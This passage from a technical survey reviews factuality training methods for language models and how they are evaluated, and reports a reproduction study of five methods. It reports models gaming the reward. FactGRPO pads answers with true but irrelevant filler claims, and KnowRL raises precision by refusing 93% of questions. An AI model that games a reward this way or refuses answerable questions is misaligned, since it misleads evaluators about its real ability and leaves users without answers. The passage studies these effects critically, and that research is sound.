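J is a judge model's rating of the rejected answer, from 0 to 1, made with the source article in view. v is the share of an answer's words that fall in runs of at least three words copied from the article. Suppose the judge rates a generic answer at 0.9, but only 5% of its words fall in such runs, compared with 20% for the reference answer. Its score is then 0.9 × 5/20, or about 0.23. An answer that scores below 0.5 counts as factually wrong. The judge is also instructed to check whether the answer preserves "important nuances, qualifications, or hedging", so a missing caveat can lower J.

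Matching words is an imperfect test of detail, since an answer gets credit for copying a common phrase but not for giving an exact date in different words.

About two thirds of the rejected answers were correct and differed from the chosen ones mainly in style. Plain DPO would still lower their probability. Yamamoto and Kawahara reverse the preference in these pairs and give each a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. If p is one third, the weight is one half, so two reversed pairs cancel the style difference in one ordinary pair. This cancellation holds at the start of training and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair.

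The method raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the articles from 56.2% to 59.2%, and three runs averaged 58.6%. Plain DPO at the same learning rate reached 56.0%, and the method without the reversal reached 55.8%.

SamPO, the length correction from Lu and colleagues, reached 57.3%, but its answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: B." Style-debiased DPO produced answers averaging 200 words at its best point in training. With more training, the average grew to 382 words, and 14% of the answers repeated text until they reached the length limit.

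None of these experiments isolates the effect of the discount for generic answers. On a second benchmark, about facts that change over time, Yamamoto and Kawahara used a simpler score without the discount, and accuracy still rose from 88.5% to 98.2%, so the reversal can work without it. Multiple-choice accuracy also does not measure how vague an answer is, since the model only has to pick the right option.

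The reversal might also help with the length confound in factuality pairs. Tian and colleagues drop pairs with equal factual precision, but a trainer could keep them, mark the longer answer as chosen, and weight them to offset the preference for short answers in the rest of the data. This would counter brevity but not vagueness, because the longer of two answers with equal factual precision can still be the vaguer one.

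## Five methods retrained on one model, and what factuality scores miss

Published gains in factuality are hard to compare because nearly every study uses its own base model, prompts and verifier. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues independently repeated five methods, then trained all five on the same model. The five are FLAME, FactAlign, the online method from Chen and colleagues (here called FactGRPO), and two methods built around short questions with known answers, KnowRL and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. On the shared benchmark, no method made the base model substantially more factual, although some made it produce less content.

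### Each method in its own setting

Lin and colleagues released neither code nor reward models for FLAME, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the training data and retrained Llama-2 70B with substitutes. The table shows their figures beside Lin and colleagues' published ones. Win rates are against the model trained with ordinary SFT and helpfulness pairs.

| Training | Precision, published | Precision, repeated | Win rate, published | Win rate, repeated |
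|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.7% | 53.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| SFT, then helpfulness pairs | 42.3% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Changed SFT | 49.5% | 54.6% | 29.1% | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 47.9% | 54.2% | 51.2% | 37.7% |

Full FLAME was again more precise than the model trained on helpfulness pairs alone, but by 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. Its win rate was 13.5 points below the published one. Much of that gap existed before training on preference pairs, since the model with the changed SFT stage already trailed its published counterpart by almost 10 points. The cause is unclear because the rebuilt SFT data lacked some examples from the original mix and a newer version of GPT-4 judged the answers. The results for these models do not include claim counts, so they can't show whether less detailed answers lowered FLAME's win rate.

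FactAlign gave the best evidence of a real improvement. Amatya and colleagues ran the released Llama-3 checkpoint and its starting model on the same 190 prompts. True claims per answer rose by 6%, from 30.5 to 32.4, and false ones fell by 19%, from 14.7 to 12.0. The number of claims per answer barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.2, so saying less cannot explain the gain in precision. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 4.2. That is smaller than the published gain of 7.3 points, but the prompts came from a newer version of LongFact, which shifts all scores.

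Their own FactAlign training run went less well. They trained Gemma-2B for three rounds without the general preference data, and F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, so the number of claims per answer rose from roughly 54 to 59. The model repeated itself less and fitted more claims into less text, but false claims increased faster than true ones.

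### A score that rises when a model stops answering

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models with GRPO. Their reward includes +2 for a correct final answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for the share of supported facts in the reasoning. If the model has probability p of being right, attempting an answer earns an average of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from the correctness term, so refusing earns more on that term when p is below two thirds.

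On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the starting models are right only about 2% of the time. Ren and colleagues report that KnowRL cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. That leaves 1.7% correct, or five of the 300 test questions, both before and after training, so the whole reduction in errors came from refusing. When they changed the reward for a refusal to −1, refusals fell back to 20.3% and wrong answers rose to 78.7%.

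The released KnowRL checkpoint went much further when Amatya and colleagues tested it on 500 SimpleQA questions:

| | Starting model | KnowRL checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among answered questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Refusals | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers, out of 500 | 9 | 2 |

The published improvement on this score, from 1.9% to 4.6%, therefore holds up, but the model answered only about 35 questions and got two right. This is the claim-count confound, with whole questions in place of claims. Refusing is still sensible for a model that is nearly always wrong, and a user may well prefer it, but it isn't evidence that the model has more factual knowledge.

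The results of their own KnowRL runs depended heavily on the settings. Four of the five runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of training questions. The fifth followed the published procedure, including an initial SFT stage, and its model refused only 0.2% of the time.

FAITH shortened answers in a different way. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each training question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it answers. It puts this estimate into the prompt in words and then trains with PPO, rewarding correct answers and favourable estimates. The SFT targets are short reference answers, such as a name or a date. After SFT on them, the average biography in the reproduction fell from 274 words to 3, and PPO left it at 3. On FAITH's own question sets, PPO raised accuracy by 0.3 points on the questions the model was thought to know,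 compared with 1.2 points in the published version without document retrieval. The retrained model almost never refused, even though 17–56% of the questions, depending on the set, were classified as unknown to it.

FactGRPO had the largest published gains. With full training, Chen and colleagues raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 47.1% and true claims from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer. The reproduction ran for only 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and true claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer.

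### The same base model for all five

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then used VeriScore to check the answers to 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca Fact instructions. The table gives averages for the 490 biographies on which all the models could be compared. The last two columns exclude true claims that do not address the prompt.

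| Model | Claims | True claims | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

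FLAME made 15% fewer claims than the base model and was no more precise. The drop in claims came from the SFT stage, after which the model made only 22.7 claims per biography. DPO then added about one. For every method, the training after SFT changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. A study that compares a finished model only with the untuned one can easily attribute the effects of SFT to the preference pairs.

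FAITH has the highest precision but is useless for writing biographies. Its answers contain 0.4 true claims on average, and its F1@20 is about a tenth of the base model's.

FactGRPO has the highest F1, and its lead of 0.017 over the base model in the last column is the only statistically significant gain apart from FAITH's precision. Without the relevance filter, its F1@20 is also higher than the base model's, 0.383 against 0.370, although its average precision and average recall are both slightly lower. This is possible because F1 is calculated for each answer and then averaged. A biography whose only claim is true has a precision of 1.0 but an F1@20 of only 0.10. Answers like this raise a model's average precision but add little to its average F1, and the base model may write more of them.

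Results were similar on the Alpaca Fact instructions. FactGRPO produced 25.4 claims per answer with 62.4% precision, while the base model produced 29.4 claims per answer with 61.8% precision.

Refusals again affected the results on short questions. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FLAME attempted 149, down from 188. Its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but its correct answers fell from 34 to 32. FactGRPO attempted far more questions than the base model and got 52 right. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, its accuracy dropped from 41.6% to 23.1%, and nearly all of that drop appeared after SFT.

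### True claims about something else

A filler claim is supported by evidence but does not address the prompt. Amatya and colleagues print several answers from an early FactGRPO run that consist almost entirely of filler claims. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it moved on to the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

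As with the question about Leon Wildes, the reward encourages this. Its main term, S/(T + 1), is 0 for a plain refusal, while the answer about Suarez scored 0.93. When the model knows nothing about a person, refusing and then discussing gardening earns close to the highest reward it can get.

To measure filler, a language model labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on Alpaca Fact for every model that wrote full answers. The size of the drop depends on whether filler is removed only from the true claims (S) or also from the total (T). Take an answer with 20 claims, of which 16 are true and 4 of those are filler. If the filler is removed only from S, it counts the same as a false claim, and precision falls from 0.80 to 12/20 = 0.60. If it is removed from both, precision is 12/16 = 0.75. The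 published figures fit the first rule. On Alpaca Fact, the filter removed 25% of FactGRPO's true claims and lowered its precision by about 25% in relative terms, from 62.4% to 47.1%.

These runs provide only weak evidence that the filler comes from training on a reward that allows it. Among the methods that answer at length, the share of biographies with at least one filler claim ranged from 36% to 46%, and FactGRPO had the lowest share. The filter lowered FactGRPO's score less than the untrained model's on biographies (4.1 points against 6.8), but more on Alpaca Fact (15.3 against 12.7). The reproduction shows that the reward credits filler. The better evidence that a model learns to exploit this is still the experiment in which Chen and colleagues rewarded precision and detail but not relevance.

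The filter makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. The drops in precision are therefore upper limits on the effect of filler, which could be little more than half as large.

VeriScore also credits repeated claims. In a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, it credited two almost identically worded statements that she was a community leader.

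### Identical answers with different scores

Because Song and colleagues take K from the models under comparison, adding or removing a model can change everyone's F1@K. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with the K from five different pools of models:

| Pool that sets K | K | Base model | FactGRPO (first run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 |
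| Ten models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| Nine models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 |
| Six models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| One model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 |

The base model's score moves by 0.11 although its answers are unchanged, while the largest gap between it and FactGRPO is 0.03. The top row is the most troubling for a study of brevity, because five versions of a model that answers in one word lowered the target to five claims, and at that target a short biography looks complete. The order of the models did not change here, but the significance of the results can change. FactGRPO's one significant gain disappears when K rises from 20 to 23.

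Researchers disagree on which claims to count when setting K to the median. *Only Say What You Know* counts only supported claims instead of all extracted ones. For an answer with 12 true claims out of 28, lowering K from 28 to 12 raises F1@K from 0.43 to 0.60.

The choice of evidence matters more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Many of the rest are presumably true but not mentioned in the article. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the base model in the ranking to above it. Preference pairs labelled against Wikipedia, as FactTune's were, have the same problem, because the article is more likely to cover all the claims in a less detailed answer.

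A factuality score also needs a rule for answers that make no claims. The benchmark gives them a precision of zero, which puts FAITH last on Alpaca Fact at 10.1%. Excluding them, as FActScore's definition does with refusals, raises FAITH to 78.1%, well above every other model's reported score, even though FAITH hardly ever makes a claim.

VeriScore's claim extraction is also noisy. Two runs on the same answers gave identical lists less than half the time. In the hand-labelled sample, annotators confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted but only 65% of its rejections, so all the precision figures are probably too low.

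### What the null result rules out

The benchmark rules out gains anywhere near the published ones for the models that Amatya and colleagues trained, because a 20-point increase in precision would have been detectable despite this noise. It doesn't show whether the methods would produce such gains with their original training.

Of the five reproductions, FactGRPO's differed most from the original training. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights on 40 GPUs, while the reproduction trained a small adapter for about a tenth of the steps. In the original-setup run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The model had therefore not yet been optimised for the reward, and its answers are little evidence of the benefits or harms of full optimisation.

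FLAME relies on training a model on its own answers, but the common benchmark trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from Llama-2-70B and from people. That is closer to the practice FLAME was meant to replace, and it may have hurt the result. The researchers had no training data for FAITH's retrieval step at the time, so they left it out of their replication, although it accounts for most of the published gain.

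Each method was also trained only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. A non-significant difference does not prove that two models are equal, and these results could be missing small improvements or losses.

By contrast, the FactAlign checkpoint, which the original researchers trained at full scale, was more accurate at the same number of claims when someone else tested it. The results suggest that at least one published gain is real, though smaller than reported, and that the recipes are hard to reproduce from what their designers released.

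Amatya and colleagues repeated the online method from Chen and colleagues but not the DPO model trained on length-matched pairs, so they did not test the length filter.

### Omission measured against a complete record

In some domains, unlike biography, one can list every fact that an answer should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used timing data from 157 Formula 1 races, from which a program can work out the facts behind each strategic decision. For a driver's tyre strategy, these are the number of stops, the laps they happened on, the changes of tyre and the finishing position. The model receives the data and must explain the decision. Recall is the share of the listed facts that the model states correctly, with no K to choose.

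The benchmark contains 7,253 decisions, and the main comparison uses a sample of 207, with prompts in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Some of the results:

| Model | Language | Claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | English | 8.9 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 8.2 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
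| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | English | 5.6 | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.981 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 was the most precise of six large models and had the lowest F1. Santillana makes this the headline result, but it holds only for Portuguese. In English, Grok 4.3 had the highest F1 of the six. The more telling comparison is between Grok's two rows. Its explanations in Portuguese made half as many claims and covered little more than half as many of the facts, and precision did not register the difference. (A content filter blocked about a third of Grok's English prompts, so the two rows do not cover quite the same decisions.)

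Here too, the number of claims doesn't measure coverage. The fine-tuned Llama model covered 97% of the facts in 5.6 claims, while Claude covered 84% in 11.7. The small Llama model had learned from templates that state exactly the listed facts, so its result isn't evidence of general ability, but it does show that an answer can cover nearly all the facts in few claims.

A second test used weather records, which contain only a few facts each. In English, Grok 4.3 again had the highest precision, 0.945, and covered 51% of the record. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest, 0.864, and covered 85%.

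Santillana also explicitly asked five models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. It would be odd for a model to leave out more when asked for everything. At one point in the study, failed calls to the claim extractor were counted as zeros, which reversed a ranking until rescoring fixed it, so it seems possible that a similar fault remains.

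Even a complete list covers only certain kinds of fact. One model said that a protected teammate was Verstappen and mentioned a title fight, but neither detail was in the data. The extractor had no category for such statements, so the explanation got a perfect precision score.

### Facts that matter more than others

Plain recall counts every missing fact equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of a question about the number of planets. An answer that leaves out that there are eight gets the same precision and recall as one that leaves out that Venus is a planet.

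*Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, weights facts by importance. For each fact extracted from documents about the prompt, a language model gives one rating from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and another for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a fact's importance is

importance = α · relevance + β · salience,

and weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total for all the facts.

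Suppose a list for a biography has four facts, and α and β are both 1. The person's profession is rated 5 and 5, which gives it an importance of 2. The birth year is rated 4 and 4, for an importance of 1.5, the first school 3 and 2, for 0.75, and a pet's name 2 and 1, for 0.25. An answer with the profession and the birth year and an answer with the school and the pet both have a plain recall of 0.5, but the first has a weighted recall of 3.5/4.5 = 0.78 and the second 1/4.5 = 0.22. Under this measure, a model that drops minor details to avoid errors would lose little recall compared with one that drops the main points.

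The study tested six models on three sets of prompts. On biographies, unweighted recall ranged from 3.0% to 10.9% and precision from 6.3% to 14.1%. On LongForm, a set of varied writing tasks, recall ranged from 4.4% to 8.5% and precision from 20.1% to 33.4%. The study concludes overall that models are better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact, the third set, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

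These percentages are too low to take at face value. The same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has a precision of 8.0% on biographies here, 25.9% in the study by Chen and colleagues and 35.1% on the common benchmark, though the people and the evidence differ. The recall figures have a separate problem, because the instructions for building the fact lists discourage general facts and ask for specific and unusual ones, which a model is least likely to mention.

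Comparisons within the study are more informative. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini made about 38. Gemini's answers covered 44.4% of the listed facts, compared with 42.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but their precision was 28.6%, compared with 38.6%. Gemini therefore made over 20 more claims per answer but gained less than two percentage points of coverage. Models covered a larger share of the facts when the researchers shortened the lists to the most important ones.

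*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that even a weighted list of facts cannot represent order or grouping. An account of a war could therefore include every important battle in the wrong order and still get full marks for recall, unless the list includes the battles' dates.
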